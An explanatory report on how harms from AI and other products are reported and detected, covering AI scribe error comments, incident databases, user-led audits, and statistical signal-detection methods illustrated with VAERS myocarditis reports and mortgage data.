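If a tenant tells her housing association only that its new chatbot is useless, staff can do nothing with the complaint. They can investigate a more detailed one. For example, she might write that on the evening of 3 March she asked the chatbot how long she had to clear her rent arrears, that it told her 28 days, and that she then received a letter giving her 14, and attach the conversation and a phone number.

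Staff can use the date to work out which version of the chatbot she used. They can also repeat her question from the conversation and see whether they get the same answer. The letter shows what she could have lost because of the error, which helps them judge how urgent it is, and they can phone her about anything she left out. If a neighbour reports the same conversation on her behalf, staff can recognise the duplicate.

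A transcript of one exchange will not capture every harm. Dai and her co-authors give the example of a chatbot that has told someone's partner for two weeks that he or she is a "chosen one". The messages may not look alarming individually, so the form needs to let people describe events over time and let relatives file reports.

A reporting system may also need to ask for personal details. An administrator can discover that a product mainly harms older people only if reporters give their ages. Asking for these details conflicts with privacy, and the Yellow Card Scheme addresses this by limiting what doctors disclose. Since 2000, they have given a patient's initials, age and a local reference number instead of the patient's name. The regulator can then ask the doctor for more information about the patient without learning who it is.

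Official forms for AI incidents collect different information. Sidhu and colleagues compared several and found that the European Commission's draft template concentrates on identifying the product, down to its serial number and software version, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts more weight on how people were using it. Ordinary users rarely know a version number, but an app could add it automatically. They may not remember exact dates either, so Sidhu and colleagues mention letting people mark a date as known, estimated or unknown.

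People give up on long forms, so every extra question reduces the number of reports. One way to limit this loss is to keep the first form short and ask for more detail only when a case looks serious, as VAERS staff do.

### A hospital's reports on its AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined reports from physicians in a large US hospital system about a scribe made by Abridge. Physicians chose whether to use it and could type a comment in the app about any note it produced. The hospital system was a client organisation acting as administrator.

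Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%). All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

The researchers used software to group comments by subject. They removed 77 comments in groups that had little to do with safety, such as praise and sentence fragments, and then regrouped the remaining 390.

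| Subject of the comments | Number | Share of the 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% |
| Details specific to sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or histories attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Problems in the assessment and treatment plan | 32 | 8.2% |
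| Problems in both the patient's history and the plan | 28 | 7.2% |

Some of these "safety-related" problems may be merely annoying, such as a badly formatted note, but others could clearly hurt someone. Physicians reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for gradually reducing a medicine, and illnesses that the patient did not have. A separate survey of 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes, found similar complaints, including invented examination findings and incorrect vaccination records. Some respondents also praised the scribes' accuracy and thought the scribes prevented mistakes that doctors make when typing and listening at once.

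The comments are most useful for deciding where to look. A hospital could tell physicians to check every dose before signing a note, and could send the supplier examples of the errors.

The comments are much less reliable as a guide to which problems are most common. Most of the sleep medicine comments seem to come from a single specialist who commented often, so they do not show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology. When the researchers kept no more than ten comments from each physician, medication errors still accounted for 21 of the 101 that remained, so at least three physicians had raised them.

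The comments also don't give an error rate. The 18.5% figure is a share of complaints, not of notes. Dividing the 72 medication comments by all 50,123 appointments gives 0.14%, but this would be the true rate only if physicians had commented on every medication error, and many probably just corrected the note. The comments are equally consistent with medication errors in about 1.4% of notes, if physicians reported one error in ten, or 14%, if they reported one in a hundred.

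To find the rate, the hospital would have to check a random sample of notes, including those of the 415 silent physicians, against recordings of the appointments. It could also compare the scribe's drafts with the versions physicians signed. A client organisation is well placed to do this because it holds the notes.

### Incident databases

In August 2026 an Australian news outlet reported that an AI scribe had added a false claim about a patient's use of psychedelic mushrooms to her medical record. The case is now number 1695 in the AI Incident Database. The news story describes one error in detail and shows how it affected the patient, which none of the hospital physicians' comments in the app could do. But it doesn't show whether the scribe often makes such errors.

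Most other entries also come from the news, and they cover all kinds of AI systems. Some from September 2026 involve police officers who misused a licence-plate reader to track women, and a man accused of making sexual images of a neighbour. The OECD runs a similar monitor that collects news articles automatically. Members of the public can submit cases to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, but neither is well suited to a report like a chatbot's wrong answer about rent arrears.

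Counting incidents is also difficult. When one model harms many people in small ways, editors have to decide whether to count one incident or thousands, a question Sidhu and her co-authors list as unresolved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. The totals also depend on what journalists choose to cover, so incident databases are better for showing what kinds of harm are possible, as tools such as RiskLens use them, than for detecting a new problem in one product.

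### Flaw reports and bounties

A flaw report describes a defect in enough detail for the maker to reproduce and fix it. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers privately tell a company about a weakness and give it time to repair the software before they publish. A bug bounty is a reward for such a report. Some security flaws affect many companies at once, and a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University helps pass warnings between them. It was set up after a destructive computer worm in 1988.

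*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three ways to improve how flaws in general-purpose AI are reported. These are a standard form for flaw reports, programmes at AI companies that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it concerns. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

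One good report is enough to identify a defect that anyone can reproduce, and waiting for a pattern would delay the repair. Other harms, such as discrimination in a bank's loan decisions, can't be seen in any single case. Dai and her co-authors therefore treat flaw reports as a useful part of a larger system. Bounties for reporting flaws also tend to attract people with technical skills, who may not be the people the product harms.

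### What users of AI can do in 2026

Users of the main chatbots can mark a reply as bad and add a comment. These comments go to the company that makes the chatbot, and outsiders cannot see how many people have raised the same problem or what the company did about it. In June 2026, Dai and her co-authors knew of no public system in mainstream use that aggregates individual reports about AI.

Public bodies offer some channels for reporting harms, but most suit severe or unlawful ones. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to national authorities about suspected breaches. California's SB 53 provides a way for companies and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. The law's narrow definition of these incidents includes deaths and injuries caused by a loss of control over an advanced model, but not ordinary bad advice.

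People can also report harm from AI through older systems for the setting where it happened, such as a hospital's safety reporting system. But many healthcare providers have no standard way to record which AI product was involved, according to an expert quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Adding a question about AI to the existing forms would be an easy improvement.

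### Users as investigators: Twitter's image cropping

Users who suspect a problem can run a user-led audit, in which they deliberately test the product for harmful behaviour instead of waiting for the problem to happen again.

The best-known case began in September 2020, when the Canadian educator Colin Madland posted pictures of himself, a white man, beside a Black colleague. Twitter used an algorithm to crop large pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only Madland. To test the algorithm, the programmer Tony Arcieri made tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, then swapped the two. The preview showed McConnell both times, so the crop did not depend on position alone. Other users tested different ties, cartoon characters and dogs.

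Such demonstrations spread quickly because anyone could repeat them, but users shared the most striking results. When the researcher Vinay Prabhu tried 92 pairs of faces, the preview favoured the Black face in 52 of them. Twitter said it had checked the algorithm for racial and gender bias before release and found none, but conceded it needed to look again.

Twitter's researchers tested its cropping algorithm for bias in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They joined randomly chosen photographs of celebrities from different groups and recorded which face the algorithm preferred. They found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. The racial gap was 7% among women and 2% among men. Users had been right that the algorithm was biased, although the bias was much weaker than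 the Obama pictures suggested. In May 2021 Twitter began to show most photographs uncropped in its phone apps because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

That summer the company published the algorithm's code and offered prizes for finding other harms. The bounty was unusual because it rewarded people for finding patterns of harm instead of isolated defects. Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, won the first prize of $3,500. He altered artificial faces step by step and found that the algorithm gave higher scores to faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and people in wheelchairs, and that it selected English text over Arabic. Twitter's own study had measured race and gender, the subjects of the public complaints. Outsiders with different concerns thought to examine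 age, disability and language.

### Users as investigators: Mozilla and YouTube

Anyone could test Twitter's cropping by posting a picture, but YouTube's recommendations are harder to examine because each person sees different ones. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, therefore built RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report videos they regretted watching. It also recorded how they had reached each video.

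McCrosky and Geurkink described the results in *YouTube Regrets* (2021). More than 37,000 people installed the extension, and between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, and volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. The rate of regret was 60% higher in countries where English is not the main language. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended under them.

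People who install such an extension are probably more worried about YouTube than most, so we can learn little about ordinary viewers from the number of reports. The comparison between recommended and searched-for videos is more reliable because the same volunteers supplied both, although people may be slower to regret something they chose themselves. The reports also revealed the language gap, which an English-speaking team testing the site on its own could easily have missed.

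YouTube responded that it had made more than 30 changes in the previous year to reduce recommendations of harmful videos. As Dai and colleagues note, it never disclosed whether it changed anything because of Mozilla's findings, so outsiders could not tell what effect the evidence had.

Mozilla's next study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), tested whether YouTube's controls stopped unwanted recommendations. Its 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that added a button for rejecting videos. The researchers randomly varied which signal the button sent to YouTube, with no signal sent for a control group, and counted how many similar videos YouTube then recommended. The most effective of YouTube's own controls, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. Because the signals were assigned at random, the differences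 between groups could not be explained by who had volunteered. The study also showed a problem with relying on user feedback, since people had for years been using buttons to tell YouTube what they did not want, with little effect.

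## How scattered reports become a statistical warning

Mozilla's researchers randomly assigned what each volunteer's button did, which gave them a fair comparison. An administrator that only collects reports has no control group, so it must decide from voluntary complaints when a cluster deserves an investigation. Drug regulators usually decide by comparing reports about one product with reports about others. A newer method instead compares the people who report with everyone exposed to the product, and an administrator can check the result after every report.

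### Comparing reports with other reports

A raw count of reports can mislead about which groups a harm affects. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* broke down the VAERS reports about COVID-19 vaccines by sex and age. Males accounted for 73% of the reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) or pericarditis (inflammation of the tissue around the heart), even though females accounted for 71% of all the reports. People aged 12 to 17 made up 21% of the reports of these two conditions but only 4% of all the reports.

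Regulators rarely know exactly how many people took a medicine, but they know how many reports they have about it and about other products. They can sort these reports into a table with four cells. In this invented example, 200 reports are about product A and 3,000 are about all other products.

| | Mention the effect | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
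| All other products | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the effect's share of A's reports by its share of the other reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (20/200) ÷ (60/3,000) = 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing the reports that mention the effect by those that do not:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = (20 × 2,940) ÷ (180 × 60) ≈ 5.4

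The two ratios are nearly equal when the effect is rare among reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, relied mainly on the ROR because it fits more easily into larger statistical models.

A PRR of 5 means that the effect makes up five times as large a share of A's reports as of other products' reports, not that A's users are five times as likely to suffer it. Suppose the maker fixes an unrelated fault that had caused 90 of A's other 180 reports. The effect now appears in 20 of 110 reports and the PRR rises to 9.1, although as many people suffer the effect as before.

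The result also depends on which reports the analyst puts in the second row. Between 1990 and July 2021, the new mRNA COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 64% of the suspected myocarditis cases in VAERS. Yet *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* calculated an ROR for myocarditis of only 0.12 for these vaccines, because it compared them with the smallpox vaccine, which doctors already knew could cause myocarditis. The low ratio shows only that myocarditis makes up a smaller share of the reports about mRNA vaccines than of those about the smallpox vaccine, so it is not evidence that the mRNA vaccines are harmless.

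A signal can also be hidden when nobody has chosen an unusual comparison. Suppose the "other products" include a product B with 1,000 reports, 200 of which mention the effect. The share of reports in the second row that mention the effect rises from 2% to 6.5%, and A's PRR falls from 5 to about 1.5. Statisticians call this masking. The Republican senator Ron Johnson (2026) alleges that an FDA official was told in March 2021 that the agency's algorithm would mask signals about COVID-19 vaccines, and that the agency kept using it after a newer algorithm had found about 25 signals that the old one missed. The worry was reasonable, because masking is a real weakness of these ratios and there were so many reports about COVID-19 vaccines. But Johnson's letter does not establish that the vaccines caused the conditions that the newer algorithm flagged.

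### When there are only a few reports

Suppose a product C has ten reports, one of which mentions the effect. Its PRR is 5 and its ROR is 5.4, the same as product A's, but a single person's headache lies behind both figures. An analyst can see the difference by calculating a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the ROR, the steps are:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

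95% interval = e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × SE)

SE is the standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved the result. The smallest cell contributes most to it, because 1/a is large when a is small. For product A, the SE is 0.27 and the interval runs from 3.2 to 9.2. For product C, the SE is 1.06 and the interval runs from 0.7 to 44. C's interval includes 1, the ROR that would mean the effect is no more prominent in C's reports than in other products' reports.

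Analysts therefore set minimum standards. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* counted a drug and an effect as a signal only if at least three reports linked them, the lower end of the ROR's interval was above 1, the PRR was at least 2, and chi-square was at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts in the four cells differ from those expected if the product and the effect were unrelated. Product A passes easily, with a chi-square of about 49, but C has too few reports to pass. Requiring three reports can delay a warning about a rare and very serious harm, so staff still need to read the serious reports one by one.

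Another way to handle small counts is Bayesian shrinkage, in which the analyst first assumes that the product and the effect are unrelated and moves away from that assumption only as far as the evidence justifies. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* defines the number of reports expected under this assumption as the product's reports times the effect's reports, divided by all reports. For product A, that is 200 × 80 ÷ 3,200 = 5. The database holds 20 reports of the effect with product A, four times as many as expected.

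A simple form of shrinkage adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts. Product A's ratio barely changes, becoming 20.5 ÷ 5.5, or 3.7. Product C has one report against an expected 0.2, and shrinkage lowers its ratio from 4.9 to 2.1. Drug safety analysts usually give the result as a base-2 logarithm called the information component, so 0 means "as expected" and each extra point means the ratio doubles. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* used such measures to check whether signals based on the ROR held up where counts were low.

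### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A 95% interval is reliable when an analyst checks the data once, at a time fixed in advance. But reports arrive continuously, and an administrator trying to catch a harm early will check repeatedly. Because the ratio fluctuates, each additional check raises the probability of finding it high by chance.

Repeating a standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm after each of ten equal batches of reports gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With a hundred batches the chance is about 37%, and it keeps rising towards certainty as the checks continue. Waiting a year and testing once would avoid this, but by then many more people might have been harmed.

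Checking many groups of people also makes a false alarm more likely. An administrator that tests 29 unrelated groups, with a 10% risk of a false alarm in each, has a 95% chance of getting at least one false alarm. If it then announces that the product is harming one particular group, such as left-handed men in their forties, it will probably be wrong.

A sequential test solves the first problem by requiring stronger evidence from the beginning, so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often anyone checks the data. Regulators already use such tests for vaccines and medical devices, mostly to compare reports of an illness with its past frequency. Dai and colleagues designed one in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* to find groups that a product harms unusually often.

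### From a group's share of reports to its risk of harm

The administrator first lists the groups it cares about and works out each one's share of the reference population. It then tests whether each group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, where the administrator chooses β. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.75, the administrator looks for evidence that the group sends more than 17.5% of the reports. Groups may overlap, and they need not be defined by age or race. A group could be the people who received a particular batch of a medicine, in which case a warning might reveal a manufacturing fault.

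A group may send many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. To separate these, let G stand for belonging to the group, R for sending a report and Y for suffering the harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives

P(G | R) ÷ P(G) = P(R | G) ÷ P(R)

The left side is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population, and the test has found that this ratio is at least β. The right side therefore shows that members of the group are at least β times as likely to report as the average person.

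The next step needs an assumption about the ratio of reports to harms. For the whole population this ratio is P(R) ÷ P(Y), and for the group it is P(R | G) ÷ P(Y | G). Suppose the group's ratio is at most b times the population's:

P(R | G) ÷ P(Y | G) ≤ b × P(R) ÷ P(Y)

Rearranging this gives the group's relative risk, meaning its risk of harm divided by the average person's:

P(Y | G) ÷ P(Y) ≥ (1/b) × P(R | G) ÷ P(R) ≥ β/b

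With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

Suppose a product has 100,000 users, 4,000 of them suffer a harm, and the administrator receives 1,000 reports. The ratio of reports to harmed users is 0.25. A group of 10,000 users sends 175 of the reports. If the group's ratio is at most 1.25 times as high, or 0.3125, then at least 175 ÷ 0.3125 = 560 of its members suffered the harm. That is at least 5.6% of the group, or 1.4 times the 4% rate among all users.

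The ratio of reports to harms differs from the reporting rate because it also includes mistaken reports. A group can have a high ratio because its injured members readily report their injuries, or because other members often blame the product for problems it didn't cause.

The weak point is b, which the administrator cannot work out from the reports alone. If members of the group send twice as many reports per harm as the average person, b is 2, and a β of 1.75 guarantees only that their relative risk is at least 0.875, so the group might be safer than average. A newspaper story, for example, could prompt young men in particular to report more. The test would correctly detect a rise in their share of the reports, but the administrator would be wrong to conclude that their risk had risen.

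A higher β leaves more room for such differences but takes more reports to confirm. It can also make some harms undetectable. If women are 55% of users, a test with β = 2 could warn about women as a whole only if they filed more than 110% of the reports, which is impossible however badly the product treats them. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with the lowest β that the assumptions about reporting allow, then trying higher values if warnings come quickly. Repeating this kind of test on the same reports does not invalidate the result.

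### Working the test by hand

Dai and colleagues tried several versions of the test and found that one based on betting best balanced speed and reliability. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The odds make the bet fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of the population. If the gambler grows rich, the group's share of reports is probably higher than that.

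The gambler's score is the natural logarithm of the money, so it starts at 0. Let p be the group's share of the population, and let x be 1 if the new report comes from the group and 0 if it does not. The update is

new score = old score + ln(1 + λ(x − βp))

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the gambler bets. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with β = 2 and λ held at 0.5, βp is 0.2. A report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can expect no gain or loss.

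Suppose six reports arrive, four of them from the group:

| Report | From the group? | Multiply by | Money | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.4 | £1.40 | 0.34 |
| 2 | No | 0.9 | £1.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.4 | £1.76 | 0.57 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.4 | £2.47 | 0.90 |
| 5 | No | 0.9 | £2.22 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.4 | £3.11 | 1.14 |

The administrator issues a warning when the score reaches ln(number of groups/α), where α is the highest overall risk of a false alarm the administrator will accept. With four groups and α = 0.1, the threshold is ln(4/0.1) = ln 40, or about 3.69. The gambler needs £40 and has £3.11, so six reports are far too few for a warning, even though two-thirds of them came from a tenth of the population.

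This threshold works because a gambler can't expect to profit from a game that is fair or stacked against her. If she started with £1 and had more than a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching £40, she could stop when she got there and would profit on average. So when a group is not over-represented, its score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever crossing the line, no matter how many times the administrator looks. If none of the four groups is over-represented, the chance that any of their scores crosses the line is at most 4 in 40, or 1 in 10, which is α.

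If half of all later reports also came from the group, a gambler starting afresh with these stakes would reach £40 after about 32 reports. Testing 29 groups instead of four would raise the target to £290, but the money grows by multiplication, so reaching it would take only about 49 reports. Detecting a small excess takes many more reports. If the group sent 25% of the reports, only slightly above the 20% limit, reaching £40 would take more than 700.

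The best λ depends on the size of the excess, which the administrator does not know. When half the reports come from the group, betting with λ = 1 cuts the wait from 32 reports to about 20. When a quarter do, a smaller λ of about 0.3 cuts it from more than 700 to about 500. The full method therefore adjusts λ after every report, raising it when the group's reports come in often and lowering it when they do not. It must set each λ before the next report arrives, because a bet chosen after seeing the result could always win.

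### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived. They defined 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% overall risk of a false alarm (α = 0.1). They set β to 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for reports of all kinds. Official figures gave the vaccinated population by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers estimated the number of vaccinated young men by assuming that every age group had the same ratio of men to women as the vaccinated population overall.

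| | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| β = 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| β = 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

In the main test, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to cross the threshold, after 61 reports. The order in which the reports arrived made the warning come a little sooner. When the researchers shuffled all the reports 100 times, the test gave a warning within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

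Health authorities had heard of heart inflammation after vaccination by the end of February. The US government's *Summary of VAERS Reports of myocarditis, pericarditis and myopericarditis following vaccination*, written to answer questions from Israel's health ministry, describes a search on 23 February that found 27 cases. Emails published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) show that on 28 February CDC staff passed on a message from Israel about a large number of reports in young people.

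Official conclusions came later. On 27 April, CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the agency had deliberately looked for a signal in more than 200 million doses and had not seen one (Reuters, 2021). On 17 May, CDC's vaccine safety group still found that reports did not exceed the expected level, but it wanted doctors to know about them (*COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report*, 2021). The group's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) of 24 May noted more cases than expected in VAERS among people aged 16 to 24 after a second dose, although a separate system based on health records did not yet show any difference.

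In June 2021, Israel's health ministry concluded that the Pfizer vaccine had probably caused the myocarditis cases there, most of them in young men (CTV News, *Israel sees probable link between Pfizer vaccine and myocarditis cases*). On 23 June, the CDC group described a "likely association" in adolescents and young adults (Rivas, 2021, *Data suggests 'likely' link between COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, rare heart issues*). Two days later, the FDA announced a warning for the vaccines' fact sheets (Indian Health Service, 2021, *FDA warns of Increased Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis*).

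The test's warning is dated five weeks before Walensky's statement, two months before the CDC's group noted an excess in VAERS, and three months before the FDA's warning. The result is promising, but the comparison makes the test look better than it is.

The most important reason is that the analysts already knew to look for myocarditis. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that doctors' published case studies might have alerted an administrator at the time. Israel's message could have done the same. Without such a hint, the administrator would have had to search many symptoms at once. Testing 1,000 symptoms in 29 groups would raise the threshold from ln 290 (5.7) to ln 290,000 (12.6). If the score had kept growing at the same pace, it would have crossed the higher threshold at about 135 reports of myocarditis. The researchers' data reached that number between 20 April and 8 May,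 so the warning would still have come before CDC's group noted the excess, but by weeks instead of months.

The files may also contain more than officials could see at the time. Dai and colleagues count 34 myocarditis reports by 22 February. The government's search a day later found only 13 cases that involved the heart muscle, and 14 of pericarditis alone. Staff had reviewed the reports and left some out, and the public files may since have gained records or corrections. An administrator working with the data available in March 2021 might therefore have received the warning later than the current files suggest.

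Finally, the test addressed a different question from the one CDC was investigating. It compared young men's share of the reports with their share of the vaccinated population. But *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) points out that myocarditis is more common in males and in young people anyway. Young men would probably have been over-represented even if the vaccines had been harmless. CDC was comparing the number of cases with the number expected without vaccination, which is slower but comes closer to showing whether the vaccine was responsible. The test was better suited to deciding which patients CDC should examine first.

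### Rejected mortgage applicants

The second trial of the method used US mortgage applications from 2019. Journalists at *The Markup* had found that lenders turned down applicants of some races more often than white applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues wanted to know whether reports from rejected applicants could have revealed such a pattern. They divided about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was labelled "healthy" in the data.

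No reporting system existed for these applicants, so the researchers simulated one. In one version, rejected applicants with healthy finances reported 90% of the time and those in the worst position 10% of the time. In another, every rejected applicant reported. A third reversed the first, so that most reports came from people whom a lender had good reason to refuse. The table gives averages over 100 random orders of the reports. The relative risks are the true values for the first group the test flagged, which the researchers could calculate from the full data.

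| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In every version, the test picked out groups that really did suffer more unjustified-looking rejections, which was better than the mathematical guarantee. When everyone rejected sent a report, the ratio of reports to harms was as much as 2.3 times the average in one group. With β = 1.8, the guaranteed relative risk was therefore only 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.8, but the true relative risk averaged 1.89. An administrator could not count on the same result elsewhere, because in these data the groups that reported most also happened to be treated worse.

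Misleading reports made the warnings faster but less accurate. When most reports came from people with poor finances, the test needed fewer reports to issue a warning, but the groups it found tended to be less severely harmed. A quicker test with only approximate protection against false alarms did much worse when β = 1.6. It issued a warning after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

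In the table, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by a factor of 11 to 26. Real applicants would report far less often than the simulated ones. If only one in 40 rejected applicants sent a report, collecting 519 reports would take almost 21,000 rejections. A large national lender might reach that number fairly soon, but a small bank might never reach it.

Even a true relative risk of 1.9 would not prove discrimination. A lender can have other reasons for refusing someone with manageable debts, such as earlier missed payments. The non-profit in the earlier example would still need the bank's files before it could sue.

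### What a signal does not establish

Because a signal does not prove causation, investigators have to check that the cases are real and compare how often they occur with how often they would occur without the product. CDC doctors reviewed 484 reports of myocarditis in people under 30 and, by the time Gargano and colleagues wrote, had confirmed that 323 met the medical definition. By then the health-record system had also begun to show more myocarditis in the week after a dose than in a later period, especially among younger males.

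*Risks of myocarditis, pericarditis, and cardiac arrhythmias associated with COVID-19 vaccination* examined hospital admissions and deaths among people vaccinated in England. It was a self-controlled study, meaning it compared each patient's risk in the four weeks after a dose with the same patient's risk at other times. A patient's sex and general health are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference in risk. The study found a raised risk after several vaccines, which is much stronger evidence of causation than any ratio of reports.

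Examining individual reports more closely often does not establish whether a product caused the harm. In December 2025, FDA staff reviewed all 96 VAERS reports of children in the United States who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination. In a memorandum that Johnson released, they classed no death as certainly caused by a vaccine, two as probably related and five as possibly related. They judged the other 89 either unlikely to be related or impossible to assess. They had autopsy reports for all seven probable or possible cases but still could not rule out other causes.

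A signal also doesn't give the absolute rate of harm. A relative risk of 1.4 could mean 14 harms instead of 10 per hundred people, or per million, and an administrator would respond differently to each. Dividing reports by users does not solve this, as the physicians' comments on the AI scribe showed. In February 2021, the US government's search of VAERS found 0.7 reported cases per million doses. By June, Gargano and colleagues had counted 40.6 per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, and 2.4 among older males. The early figure hid the higher risk to young males because it averaged over everyone vaccinated, and doctors had probably also become more alert to the condition by June.

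Better estimates come from records that include people who never filed a report. The English study estimated that a second dose of Moderna's vaccine caused ten extra cases of myocarditis per million people aged 16 or over, compared with 40 after a positive test for the virus. In 2025 the FDA required manufacturers to add a rate estimated from insurance claims to the vaccines' labels. The rate was about 27 cases per million doses for males aged 12 to 24 and 8 per million for everyone aged six months to 64 years, according to Epocrates' *FDA updates mRNA COVID-19 vaccine labels to highlight rare myocarditis risk*.

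## Detecting harms in public posts and usage records

Insurance claims and hospital records include people who never file a report, but only if they see a doctor about the harm. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot for comfort may never tell a doctor but might post about it on a public forum, and the company that runs the chatbot has records of the conversations. Researchers have searched both the posts and the company's records for signs of harm. The records cover far more people than the posts, which come from a small and unusual minority of users, but outsiders can read only the posts.

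### What ChatGPT users posted on Reddit

r/ChatGPT, a discussion forum on Reddit, opened the day after ChatGPT did. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 users made there between December 2022 and November 2025. They wanted to find subjects nobody had thought to look for, so they did not search for words such as "therapy" or "lonely".

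The researchers first ran every post through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, but a person can't interpret the numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each post's list from at most four of 128 learned building blocks, called features. Because the network can use so few per post, the features tend to match things that many posts have in common, such as login problems or songwriting.

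The language model GPT-4.1-mini then suggested three readable labels for each feature, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted which posts had the feature. They dropped 42 features that were too vague, too rare or irrelevant, such as those about image generation. For the other 86, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each label fitted each post. The researchers could then calculate the share of each day's posts about a given subject and smooth the result over 30 days.

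| Subject | Share of posts, January 2023 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% (November 2025) |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% (November 2025) |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025, the peak) |

As ChatGPT became an ordinary product, forum posts about many everyday subjects became less common, while posts about emotional subjects became more common. On a typical day with 107 posts, the number about therapy rose from less than one to about three. A moderator who read the forum every day could easily have missed this increase.

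To date the change, the researchers fitted a line to each subject's share and allowed it to bend only on the dates of twelve OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamplings of the posts and accepted a bend if it appeared in at least half. The lines for therapy and attachment both bent upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. This date is approximate, because the nearest alternatives were in January and July of that year. A rise that began in April, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats, would probably also have been dated to 13 May. Dai and her co-authors make no formal claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

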